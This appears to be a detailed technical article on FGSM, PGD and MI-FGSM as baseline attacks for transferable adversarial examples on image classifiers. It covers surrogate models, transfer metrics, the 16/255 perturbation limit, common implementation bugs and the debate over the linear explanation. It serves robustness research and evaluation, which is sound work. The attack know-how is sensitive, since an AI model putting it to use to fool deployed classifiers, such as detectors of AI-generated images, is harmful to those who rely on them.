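# FGSM, PGD and MI-FGSM as baselines for transferable adversarial examples

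## Adversarial examples, surrogate models and transfer

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a set limit, so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Most of the research uses photographs, and the altered picture looks much like the original to a person. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* and reported that examples made for one neural network often caused errors in others, including networks with a different number of layers or different training images. This property, called transferability, matters in practice because it lets an attacker attack a model without access to its internals. Researchers who study it usually start from the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), its multi-step versions (I-FGSM and PGD) and a version with momentum (MI-FGSM).

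### The problem that the attacks solve

A classifier assigns an input one of a fixed list of labels. ImageNet, the photograph collection used for most of the results in this field, has 1,000 labels. A neural network classifies an input in layers, each of which combines the previous layer's outputs according to a set of weights. Training adjusts these weights. The last layer produces one number per label, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the network predicts the label with the highest probability.

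The cross-entropy loss measures how badly the network does on one image. It is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the true label. If there are three labels with logits 2, 1 and 0, and the first label is correct, the softmax probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the loss is 0.41. If an altered image swaps the first two logits, the true label's probability falls to 0.24, the loss rises to 1.41 and the network gives the wrong answer. Raising the loss is a good but imperfect proxy for causing an error. With 1,000 labels, a loss below 0.69 (the logarithm of 2) guarantees a correct answer and a loss above 6.91 (the logarithm of 1,000) guarantees a wrong one. Between these values, whether the answer is correct depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other labels.

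Training uses the gradient of this loss with respect to the weights, which shows how to change them to lower the loss. An attack keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the image. This gradient has one entry for each pixel value, or 150,528 entries for a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), which introduced FGSM, pointed out that backpropagation, the standard algorithm for training networks, can compute this gradient too. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) uses a training procedure that computes both gradients in a single backward pass, changing the image to raise the loss and the weights to lower it.

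Write x for the original image, y for its true label, f for the network and L for the loss. Every attack in the family looks for an approximate solution to the same problem:

maximise L(f(x′), y) over x′, subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε

The L∞ norm on the right is the largest change to any single pixel value, and ε is the perturbation limit, usually 16 on the 0–255 scale. The limit applies to each value separately, so an attack may change all 150,528 values by ε at once. Goodfellow and colleagues explained why many small changes can have a large effect. In a linear model with n inputs and weights of average magnitude m, moving every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign changes the output by εmn. This change grows with n, even though no input moves by more than ε.

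Nobody can solve this maximisation problem exactly for a deep network, because the loss is not a concave function of the pixels and may have many separate peaks. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, proposed viewing the known attacks as different attempts to solve it, with FGSM taking a single step and PGD taking many. Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest perturbation that would produce a chosen wrong label. Maximising the loss within a fixed perturbation limit suits a comparison better, because every attack then has the same limit.

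The problem as written is untargeted, so any wrong label will do. A targeted attack instead minimises the loss for one chosen wrong label. It succeeds only if the model gives exactly that label, which is much harder to achieve on a model that the attacker has not examined. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026), a review and benchmark of more than a hundred attacks, allows 10 steps for untargeted attacks and 300 for targeted ones. Targeted examples transferred poorly in an early experiment in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016). An iterative attack towards the label that the network rated least likely fooled that network on more than 99% of images. Closely related networks misclassified only 9 to 15% of the successful images, even though any wrong label counted.

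### Why the attacker needs a surrogate

White-box testing means running the finished images on the model whose gradients produced them. The attacker has full access to that model, including its architecture, weights, loss and gradients. In black-box testing, the attack does not use the internals of the model under test. Wang and colleagues classify black-box attacks by the information they use. Score-based attacks query the model for its logits, decision-based attacks query it for the label alone, and transfer-based attacks do not query it.

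The gradient with respect to the pixels depends on every layer of the network, so computing it requires the architecture and the weights. An attacker who can send queries may work around this, but each query takes time or money, and a large number of them may exceed a quota or attract attention. In *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017) judged the number needed on a dataset the size of ImageNet impractical for real attacks, and set out to attack without any. The attacker instead computes the gradients on a surrogate model, which does the same task and is often a published network with downloadable weights, and presents the resulting adversarial examples to the victim model. Awad and colleagues state the strict form of this rule, in which the attacker has full access to one or more surrogates, has no access to the victim's parameters or gradients, and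 sends the victim no queries while making the examples.

In a robustness study, the researcher usually has both the surrogate and victim models on the same machine, so "black-box" describes the information the attack uses rather than what the researcher can access. This restriction is easy to break by accident. For example, if the researcher chooses the step size that causes the most errors on the victim, the attack has used the victim's outputs.

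Goodfellow and colleagues argued that an image made to fool one network can fool another because networks trained for the same task learn similar functions, and because the perturbation's direction is what matters and need only roughly match the second model's gradient. They tested part of this by making examples on a deep network for handwritten digits and giving them to a shallow linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A less linear classifier of a quite different kind agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. Goodfellow and colleagues claimed only that linear behaviour accounts for a significant proportion of shared errors, which seems about right for this evidence. The results also give a reason to expect that transfer will depend heavily on which two models are involved.

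### The first transfer attacks

Szegedy and colleagues found modest transfer rates in early tests. Examples made on one small digit network fooled a somewhat larger one 6.6% of the time, and examples made on the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time. Random noise of greater size fooled neither network, so the errors came from the direction of the change.

Transfer became a working attack in 2016. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) uploaded a set of handwritten digits to MetaMind, an online service that trained a network on them and returned only labels. They then trained their own surrogate, which they called a substitute, starting from 150 digit images labelled by the service. Over six rounds, they generated new images in the directions where the surrogate's output changed fastest, had the service label them, and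 trained the surrogate on the results. The surrogate reached only 81.20% accuracy, compared with the service's 94.97%, but the hosted network misclassified 84.24% of the FGSM examples made on it. The rate was nearly as high, at 78.72%, for a surrogate that started from 100 digits drawn by hand on a laptop trackpad.

In a second paper that year, *Transferability in Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016) went beyond neural networks. With logistic regression as the surrogate and 800 queries, they made digit classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google misclassify 96.19% and 88.94% of adversarial examples. They also found that transfer varied widely between types of model. A decision tree misclassified between 47.20% and 89.29% of examples made on other kinds of model, while a deep network misclassified between 0.82% and 38.27%.

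These results started the field but are a poor benchmark for a present-day study. The attackers trained the surrogate by querying the victim, which the current baselines do not allow. The perturbation limit was 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost five times the customary 16/255, and the images were nearly black-and-white digits that a person can still read after such a change. The percentages also include images that the victim would have misclassified anyway, since Amazon's classifier was 92.17% accurate on unaltered digits.

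### Attack success rate and transfer rate

Two measures of transfer are in common use, and they can give quite different numbers for the same experiment. Suppose a researcher makes adversarial examples from 1,000 images, all of which both models classify correctly before any change. The results might be these:

| | Victim fooled | Victim not fooled | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Surrogate fooled | 350 | 350 | 700 |
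| Surrogate not fooled | 60 | 240 | 300 |
| Total | 410 | 590 | 1,000 |

The attack success rate is the share of all adversarial images tested that the victim misclassifies, here 410 out of 1,000, or 41%. The transfer rate counts only the images that fooled the surrogate and asks how many of those also fool the victim: 350 out of 700, or 50%. The 60 images that fooled the victim alone raise the first figure and drop out of the second. (The white-box success rate, on the surrogate itself, is 70%.)

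The attack success rate applies to an attacker who submits every image, and the transfer rate to one who first checks the images on the surrogate and discards the failures. Kurakin and colleagues reported both for 1,000 ImageNet images at a limit of 16, using two copies of the Inception v3 network from separate training runs. FGSM clearly beat the basic iterative method, another name for I-FGSM, by transfer rate (56% to 46%), but the two were nearly equal by error rate over all images (52% to 51%). The iterative attack fooled the surrogate on more images, which gave it a larger denominator in the transfer rate and more images to contribute to the error rate.

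Another problem with error rates is that Inception v3 misclassifies roughly a fifth of unaltered ImageNet images, which count as successful attacks unless the researcher removes them first. *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) avoids this by defining the transfer rate only over images that both models classify correctly before the attack and that fool the surrogate after it. The paper's rationale is that otherwise the rate, which should measure transfer alone, would also depend on the accuracy of the two models and the strength of the attack on the surrogate.

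Papers name these measures inconsistently, so readers need to check the denominator to see which one a paper used. Papernot and colleagues, in the MetaMind study, used "success rate" for errors on the surrogate and "transferability" for the victim's error rate over all examples. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define "fooling rate" as the transfer rate given here, but their glossary describes it as the share of images that the target model misclassifies. Awad and colleagues report the victim's accuracy on the adversarial images, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

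### What a baseline is for

A baseline in this field is a fixed attack that takes little compute and that anyone can run under standard settings. A new attack has to beat it to justify its extra complexity. A defended model has to withstand it to count as robust, though a stronger attack may still succeed. Dong and colleagues intended MI-FGSM to be used this way, and it has become the default starting point. Wang and colleagues build most of their tests of other techniques on it.

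Their benchmark also shows that a weak baseline can make a newer method look better than it is. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, they averaged success rates over thirteen models, including the surrogate. I-FGSM scored 27.7%, MI-FGSM 38.3%, and AI-FGTM, a later and more elaborate method, 36.3%. Compared only with I-FGSM, AI-FGTM would look like an improvement of almost nine percentage points, but it does slightly worse than MI-FGSM, the method it was meant to supersede.

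All the baselines use the sign of a gradient. FGSM computes the gradient once and moves every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. I-FGSM takes many smaller steps, computing a new gradient each time and keeping the result within ε of the original image. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) describes PGD as I-FGSM from a random starting point. MI-FGSM keeps a running sum of normalised gradients and steps along the sign of that sum.

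## Setting the perturbation limit at 16 out of 255

A researcher has to choose the perturbation limit, ε, before running any of these attacks. Halving or doubling the usual limit of 16 can change a success rate as much as switching baselines, so a success rate means little unless the limit is also stated.

### What a limit of 16 permits

An image file stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. With ε = 16, an attack may raise or lower each number by up to 16, so a value of 100 can end up anywhere from 84 to 116. A value of 250 can fall to 234 but can only rise to 255, the largest number the file can hold. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, combined the two restrictions in one clipping formula. If x is the original value and x′ is the value that the attack proposes, the clipped value is

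min(255, x + ε, max(0, x − ε, x′))

A limit of 16 is only about 6% of the full range, but these attacks use nearly all of that limit. FGSM changes every value by the full 16 unless its gradient is exactly zero or the value reaches 0 or 255 first. Two neighbouring pixels that started out identical can therefore end up 32 levels apart.

The L2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, depends on how many values change, while the L∞ norm does not. For a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, the limit allows an L2 size of at most 16/255 × √150,528, or about 24.3 on the 0–1 scale. For a 299 by 299 image, the maximum is about 32.5. Two attacks with the same ε can differ in L2 size because a multi-step attack may undo some of its earlier steps. Dong and colleagues suggested that MI-FGSM's steadier steps give it a larger L2 size than I-FGSM and that this may help it transfer.

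"Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum" also tests an L2 limit, set to the L2 norm of a perturbation that changes every value by 16. This is looser than an L∞ limit of 16 because the attack can change some values by much more than 16 if it changes others by less. Against one model trained to resist attacks, MI-FGSM succeeded on 59.8% of images under the L2 limit and 37.6% under the L∞ limit. Papers and code may describe either limit as "16", so it is worth checking which norm they use.

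### Converting the limit between scales

Different programs store pixel values on different scales, and ε has to be on the same scale as the image. The table gives the usual limit, two smaller ones and the usual step size for a ten-step attack.

| Scale of the pixel values | Limit of 4 | Limit of 8 | Limit of 16 | Step of 1.6 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 to 255 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 1.6 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.0157 | 0.0314 | 0.0627 | 0.0063 |
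| −1 to 1 | 0.0314 | 0.0627 | 0.1255 | 0.0125 |
| Normalised, standard deviation 0.229 | 0.0685 | 0.1370 | 0.2740 | 0.0274 |

A perturbation limit of 0.0627 is 16 out of 255 for an image on the 0–1 scale, but 8 out of 255 for one on the −1 to 1 scale.

Only the last row causes trouble. Many published ImageNet networks expect normalised images, so the code divides the pixel values by 255, subtracts the average for each colour channel and divides by that channel's standard deviation. The subtraction doesn't change the difference between an altered image and its original, but dividing by the standard deviation rescales it. The usual standard deviations are 0.229 for red, 0.224 for green and 0.225 for blue, so a limit of 16 becomes about 0.274, 0.280 and 0.279.

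The common bug is to normalise the image first and then run the attack with ε = 16/255. The attack then changes the normalised values by at most 0.0627, which is only 3.7 on the 0–255 scale for red and 3.6 for green and blue. The study reports a limit of 16 but has used one below 4. The mistake isn't visible in the output. Normalising divides by a positive number, which doesn't change the sign of the gradient, so FGSM still moves each value in the right direction and only seems to be a weak attack. A study that tests a defence this way will overestimate how well the defence works.

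A related bug is clipping the normalised image to the range from 0 to 1. Normalised values run from about −2.1 to 2.6, so this damages the picture. A red value of 0 becomes 124, a change far beyond the limit of 16, so the victim model's errors may have little to do with the attack.

The simplest way to avoid both bugs is to make normalisation the first layer of the model. The attack then works on an ordinary 0–1 image, and backpropagation takes care of the division. Whatever the code does, the researcher should convert some finished images back to the 0–255 scale and measure the largest difference from the originals. For FGSM it should be 16 on almost every image. A result near 4 points to normalisation, and a result of 8 or 32 points to confusion between the 0–1 and −1 to 1 scales. (Rounding when the program saves the images can add a small discrepancy.)

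### How 16 became the usual limit

The limit of 16 goes back to experiments at Google Brain in 2016. In the paper that introduced the clipping formula, Kurakin and colleagues attacked an Inception v3 network on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with ε ranging from 2 to 128. FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest values of ε. Accuracy then stayed roughly level up to ε = 32 and fell almost to zero by 128, where the noise made the pictures unrecognisable to people as well. For the rest of the paper they used 16 as the upper bound, because attacks within it already caused plenty of errors and, in their own judgement, such changes "are only perceived as a small noise (if perceived at all)".

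Their follow-up paper on adversarial training that year, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, kept the same limit. Kurakin and colleagues trained on perturbations of varying sizes up to 16 and fixed the size at 16 for their main tables of transfer results.

A public competition then used 16 as its largest limit. Google Brain organised it for the machine-learning conference NIPS 2017 (now NeurIPS) and hosted it on Kaggle. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes three tracks: untargeted attacks, targeted attacks and defences. Entrants submitted programs, and the organisers ran every attack against every defence. The attacks could not query the defences. For each batch of 100 images, the organisers drew a limit at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16, passed it to the attack and allowed 500 seconds of running time. They then projected the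 finished images back within the limit, so an attack could not gain by exceeding it.

An attack scored one point each time a defence misclassified one of its images, and nothing for an image it failed to produce in time. The organisers divided the total by the number of defences times the number of images. The final round had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences. The winning untargeted attack, which applied MI-FGSM to an ensemble of eight surrogates, scored 78.2%, and the organisers' FGSM baseline scored 34.6%. These scores are averages over four perturbation limits with a mean of 10, so they are not comparable with success rates at a limit of 16.

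The contest's images remained in use after it ended. The organisers wanted images that no entrant had trained on, so they collected new ones that did not appear in any public dataset, labelled them with an ImageNet classifier and checked the labels by hand. They released 1,000 for development and kept 5,000 secret for the final round.

Dong and colleagues, the winning team, set the limit at 16, the top of the competition's range, in all the main experiments of their MI-FGSM paper. Researchers proposing later methods had to use the same value to compare their results with these. Nine years on, Wang and colleagues still set ε at 16/255, with ten steps of 1.6/255, and describe this as common practice. The steps add up to exactly 16/255, so a pixel reaches the limit only if all ten move it in the same direction. Wang and colleagues use the competition's 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images, shrunk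 from 299 to 224 pixels on each side.

### How success changes with the limit

Raising the limit increases transfer much more than it increases errors on the surrogate. Kurakin and colleagues attacked an ordinary Inception v3 network with I-FGSM and measured an accuracy of 31.4% at ε = 2 and 25.9% at ε = 16, compared with 78.3% on unaltered images. Almost all of the surrogate's loss of accuracy therefore occurs by ε = 2.

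Kurakin and colleagues tested transfer between two separately trained copies of the same network. When they raised ε from 8 to 16, the number of images that fooled the surrogate rose by less than 1% in relative terms, while the number that also fooled the second copy rose by more than 20%. An attacker who tests only on the surrogate would therefore see almost no reason to use the larger limit. For example, if 700 images fool the surrogate at ε = 8 and 280 of them transfer, the transfer rate is 40%. At ε = 16, fewer than 707 would fool the surrogate and more than 336 would transfer, a rate above 47.5%.

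Dong and colleagues varied the limit more widely, from 1 to 40, with Inception v3 as the surrogate and a 152-layer ResNet as the victim. On the surrogate, the success rates of I-FGSM and MI-FGSM soon reached 100% as the limit increased, while FGSM became less successful at large limits. FGSM takes a single step, so it relies on the loss being close to linear over the whole distance, and this approximation gets worse as the step grows. On the victim, the success rates of all three attacks rose roughly linearly with the limit, and MI-FGSM's rose fastest.

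However, the experiment kept the step size at 1, so the number of steps grew along with ε. In another test at a fixed limit of 16, the same team found that extra steps made I-FGSM transfer less well. Part of the gap between I-FGSM and MI-FGSM at large limits may therefore come from the number of steps, and the curves do not show the effect of ε alone.

The straight line does not hold in general either. In *RAID*, Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues (2025) ran PGD against detectors of AI-generated images, using six detectors as surrogates and a seventh as the victim. They measured success by the percentage fall in AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random AI-generated image above a random real one. Averaged over the seven possible victims, the fall was 64.8% at a limit of 8, 78.7% at 16 and 86.8% at 32. Success was already high at 8, which left less to gain from each doubling. Random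 noise within the same limits reduced AUROC by only 9.8 to 15.9%, so the larger perturbations did not work simply by degrading the image.

Their results also show that a study that changes ε must also change the step size. At a limit of 8, success was 64.8% with a step of 0.01 on the 0–1 scale but 40.1% with a step of 0.05, which is larger than the limit. At a limit of 16, the best of the three steps they tried was 0.03. They picked these steps by looking at the victims' results, which probably inflates the averages a little. Keeping the step at a fixed fraction of ε, such as a tenth, avoids the problem without using the victim.

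### Whether people can see the change

Papers on these attacks often call their perturbations imperceptible. At a limit of 16, the evidence is mostly against them.

*Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015) estimated from example images that sign-based perturbations become visible at about 15, close to the limit of 16 that Kurakin and colleagues later chose. For perturbations from L-BFGS, an optimiser that spreads the change less evenly, the largest single change could reach about 100 before the perturbation became visible. The L∞ norm is thus a rough guide to visibility, and a perturbation within a given limit is easier to see when the attack changes every pixel by the full amount allowed.

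Tests on larger groups of people suggest a lower threshold. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, recruited 330 people online and showed each of them 50 pictures of birds, 224 pixels on each side. These were ten original photographs and attacked copies of each at limits of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Participants had to decide whether each picture had been altered. They rarely noticed the smallest changes, but they spotted a majority of the altered images at a limit of 4 and more than 80% at a limit of 8. The study did not test a limit of 16, but changes twice as large would presumably be no harder to spot.

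These participants had an advantage over an ordinary viewer because they had seen examples of altered images beforehand, knew what to look for, and saw several versions of the same photograph. The results show that people can detect a change of 8 when they look for it, but not how often someone scrolling past a picture would notice.

A smaller study, *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation* (2019), did include 16. Shah, Jain and colleagues asked 36 people to rate how visible the changes were in 31 pairs of images. The mean score stayed below 2 for limits from 1 to 8 and was above 2.5 for 16 and 32. The researchers attacked networks that locate body joints, so the perturbations may look slightly different from those made on a classifier, but the rise between 8 and 16 fits the other evidence.

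Automatic measures of image similarity support the same conclusion. Eddoubi and colleagues used SSIM and LPIPS. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. LPIPS compares the features a neural network computes from each image, and equals 0 for identical images.

| Limit | Mean SSIM | Mean LPIPS |
|---|---:|---:|
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
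| 32 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Raising the limit from 8 to 16 lowers similarity more than raising it from 16 to 32 by the first measure, and about the same amount by the second. Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call any of their perturbations imperceptible, because neither measure establishes what a person would see.

Visible noise is a smaller problem than a change to what the picture shows. If an attack adds or removes an object, the original label may no longer be right, and a model that gives a different answer is not clearly wrong. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) gives an example at 16/255, which it describes as the norm for robustness tests on ImageNet. The attack erased the kerb beside a bobsled and added faint images to the white background. However, the attacked model had been trained for robustness, and perturbations made on such models tend to look more like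 real objects than those made on ordinary models. The example is a good reason to worry about a limit of 16 in white-box tests of defended models, but it is weaker evidence about FGSM or MI-FGSM on an ordinary surrogate.

The main subject of an ordinary photograph generally stays recognisable at this limit. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. With limits from 2 to 16 and no time pressure, people chose the version that the attack had pushed towards "cat" slightly more often than chance, by roughly 3 to 7 percentage points across three experiments, and the bias grew as the limit increased. People had to choose between two nearly identical pictures, and the effect is far too small to suggest that they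 would mistake the subject at a limit of 16.

### Choosing one limit or several

The best argument for a limit of 16 is that it makes the differences between the baselines easier to measure. Dong and colleagues used Inception v3 as the surrogate and the 152-layer ResNet as the victim, and FGSM succeeded on 25.3% of images, I-FGSM on 16.2% and MI-FGSM on 35.6%. MI-FGSM's lead over FGSM was 10.3 points, with a margin of error of about 4 points for 1,000 images. If success grows in proportion to the limit, the lead at a limit of 4 would be only 2.6 points, with a margin of error of about 2.3. A study at 4 would need many more images to reach the same confidence about which attack is better.

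The case for a limit of 16 is stronger when the victim is hard to fool. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a vision transformer (a network with a very different architecture) as the victim, Wang and colleagues recorded success rates of only 11.9% for FGSM, 7.5% for I-FGSM and 14.5% for MI-FGSM, even at 16. At a much smaller limit, the rates would be too close to zero for a useful comparison.

A limit of 8 may separate newer attacks better than 16 on easier victim models, because differences between strong attacks shrink as success rates approach 100%. Against VGG-16, an older convolutional network, MI-FGSM scored 57.9% in the same benchmark, but a later attack called RAP scored 87.8%.

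A limit of 16 is still a sensible main setting for a study that compares transfer attacks, largely because the published results use it. It does not support a claim that the perturbations are invisible. A paper that claims this should also report results at 4 and 8, and ideally test whether people can see the perturbations, since viewers who are looking for changes can often find them even at 4.

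A study of a defended model should also report results at several limits, because a test at one limit can miss failures at others. White-box robustness studies on ImageNet commonly use 4/255, and a model that resists changes of that size may do badly at 16/255 without contradicting its designers' claims. A model can also resist large perturbations but fail on smaller ones. Kurakin and colleagues found that networks trained on perturbations of one fixed size became robust only to that size, so they varied the size during training.

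Limits of 4, 8 and 16 cover most of these cases. With ten steps, a step size of one tenth of the limit is 0.4, 0.8 or 1.6 on the 0–255 scale. The first two are less than one level, so the program has to keep pixel values as decimals while the attack runs. If it rounds to whole numbers after every step, each step of 0.4 is lost and the image never changes.

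## Running the single-step attack (FGSM)

The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient per image. The program runs the image through the surrogate, computes the loss for the true label and backpropagates it to the pixels. It adds ε to every value with a positive gradient, subtracts ε from every value with a negative one, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 255. Before clipping, the attack is

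x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(f(x), y))

FGSM uses only the sign of each gradient component, so multiplying the loss by a positive number doesn't change the perturbation. For example, summing the loss over a batch of images gives the same perturbation as averaging it.

### Deriving the attack

FGSM replaces the loss with a straight-line estimate. Write g for the gradient at the original image and η for the perturbation x′ − x. If the perturbation is small, then

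L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + g₁η₁ + g₂η₂ + … + gₙηₙ

L(x) is fixed, so the attack has to make the rest of the sum as large as possible. The L∞ limit lets each ηᵢ take any value from −ε to ε independently, so the attack can maximise each term separately. The term gᵢηᵢ is largest at ηᵢ = ε if gᵢ is positive and at ηᵢ = −ε if gᵢ is negative. Either way it contributes ε|gᵢ|, so the estimated rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Even a pixel with a tiny gradient changes by the full ε, because changing it less would not allow a larger change to any other pixel.

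Under an L2 limit, a large change to one pixel leaves less room to change the others, so the best step is proportional to the gradient itself.

Here is the calculation for an image of four pixel values with ε = 16:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original value | 120 | 250 | 10 | 200 |
| Gradient (loss per level) | 0.020 | 0.005 | −0.010 | −0.001 |
| Value after the step | 136 | 266 | −6 | 184 |
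| Value after clipping | 136 | 255 | 0 | 184 |
| Final change | +16 | +5 | −10 | −16 |
| Estimated rise in loss | 0.320 | 0.025 | 0.100 | 0.016 |

The total estimated rise is 0.461. Without clipping it would have been 0.576, so FGSM is somewhat weaker on images with large areas of pure black or white. A step proportional to the gradient, scaled so that its largest change is also 16, would change the pixels by 16, 4, −8 and −0.8, for an estimated rise of only 0.421.

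### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a linear model's output can change by εmn, where ε is the limit on the change to each input value, m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of input values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If m = 0.001 and ε = 16/255, the output changes by 0.0627 × 0.001 × 150,528, or about 9.4. If that output is a label's logit and the other logits stay the same, the label's probability relative to any other label rises more than 12,000-fold. A greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has only 784 values, so the same m and ε change the output by about 0.05.

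The changes add up only because the attack matches the sign of each one to the sign of its weight. If every pixel moved up or down by 16 at random, most of the effects would cancel. With all weights at a magnitude of 0.001, the output would typically change by about 0.024, nearly 400 times less than under the attack.

FGSM is exact for logistic regression, a linear model with two labels, because the straight-line estimate of the model's output equals the actual output. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, FGSM raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

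Their best-known results come from the full ten-digit task on MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.25, a softmax classifier with no hidden layers misclassified 99.9% of the FGSM images. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several weighted sums, misclassified 89.4% and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest because the limit was about 64 on the 0–255 scale, four times the usual one, and the images were small and nearly black-and-white. For an Inception v3 network on ImageNet, Kurakin and colleagues report a white-box error rate of 63 to 69% for limits from 2 to 32.

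### The linear explanation

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they are too linear. They considered this a much simpler explanation than Szegedy and colleagues' suggestion that adversarial examples sit in rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, like the rational numbers among the reals. Designers favour nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train. The most common is the ReLU, which outputs its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If a network responds almost linearly to its input pixels, the dimension argument applies to it too, and many small changes can add up to a wrong answer.

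"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" supports its linear account with a plot of a network's ten logits as a digit image moves steadily along its FGSM direction. The logits followed a few nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε, which suggests that adversarial examples are not confined to small, isolated regions of input space. The result also fits the paper's account of transfer. In the linear estimate, a perturbation raises a second model's loss whenever its dot product with that model's gradient is positive, and it causes an error if ε is large enough.

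They also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, a much less linear model that is confident only near particular points. It misclassified 55.4% of the FGSM digits, with an average confidence of only 1.2% in its wrong answers. But the network was a weak classifier to begin with, and the deeper RBF networks they tried were hard to train.

### Evidence against it

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the dimension argument. Adding pixels increases both the effect of the perturbation and the model's output on the unaltered image, so the ratio between them can stay the same. They enlarged the 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels on each side and trained a linear classifier at each size. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%, and the average change per pixel needed to fool them on 99% of the digits was about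 the same, although the larger images had over 50 times as many pixels.

They also constructed a linear problem with no adversarial examples. Every image had random noise in its left half, and the right half was black in one class and white in the other. The trained classifier ignored the noise and weighted all the pixels in the right half equally. Moving an image to the boundary between the classes turned its right half grey, so a person would also have found it ambiguous.

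These examples show that whether a small perturbation succeeds depends on the size of the model's output as well as on linearity and the number of pixels. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) states that a linear classifier has a small adversarial perturbation if its output on the original image is much smaller than the L2 norm of its weights. Under an L∞ limit, the sum of the absolute weights replaces the L2 norm. That sum was about 150.5 in the 224-pixel example, so an image with an output of 5 would reach the boundary at ε = 8.5 on the 0–255 scale, while one with an output of 20 would need ε = 34.

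Tanay and Griffin explain adversarial examples by the tilt of the classifier's decision boundary. Training images vary little in some directions, so the boundary can tilt along those directions until it lies very close to the data, with almost no loss of accuracy. A small step in such a direction then crosses the boundary.

Another objection is that ordinary networks are not very linear along the path that FGSM takes. A ReLU network is exactly linear within each of many regions, and its gradient changes when the image crosses from one region to the next. Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, developed a method that finds every crossing on the line between two images. They applied it to lines from test images to FGSM versions that the network misclassified. These lines crossed many regions. For ordinarily trained networks, the median FGSM line crossed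 1.36 times as many regions per unit of distance as a line in a random direction.

Crossing many regions would matter little if the gradient were similar in all of them, and Sotoudeh and Thakur acknowledged that the explanation does not need exact linearity. They therefore compared the gradient at the original image with the gradients along the way. The average difference was more than 250%, which is hard to reconcile even with approximate linearity.

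Robust models tend to be more linear than other models, which also counts against the explanation that linearity causes the vulnerability. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) measured how far models depart from linearity near 10,000 ImageNet images and found departures about two orders of magnitude smaller in robust models. Part of that gap may exist only because a robust model's output changes less in every direction.

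The most detailed measurements are in *How Local Is Local Enough?* (Szymkowiak, Bartkowiak and colleagues, 2026), which tests how far an image can move before a network's response differs from the linear prediction by more than 10%. For seven trained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features, the median distance in random directions was between 0.05 and 0.31 levels on the 0–255 scale, depending on the encoder. An FGSM step of 16 levels is at least 50 times as long. The paper also tests ResNet-50 models trained to resist attacks. For models trained with L2 limits, the distance was about the same as without such training. For those trained with L∞ limits of 1 to 4 levels, it was roughly twice as long, but still less than half a level.

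### What survives of the argument

The linear estimate predicts the direction of a change much better than its size. Szymkowiak and colleagues also studied ODIN, a method for detecting images unlike the training data, which takes one small step, here 0.357 levels, along the sign of a gradient. Across four classifiers and two sets of images, the model's score typically changed by 31 to 64% of the predicted amount, but moved in the predicted direction for at least 97.8% of images. FGSM needs only the direction, because the perturbation limit sets the length of its step. But ODIN's step is about 45 times shorter than a 16-level FGSM step, so the result does not guarantee that the direction is still right at the end of the FGSM step.

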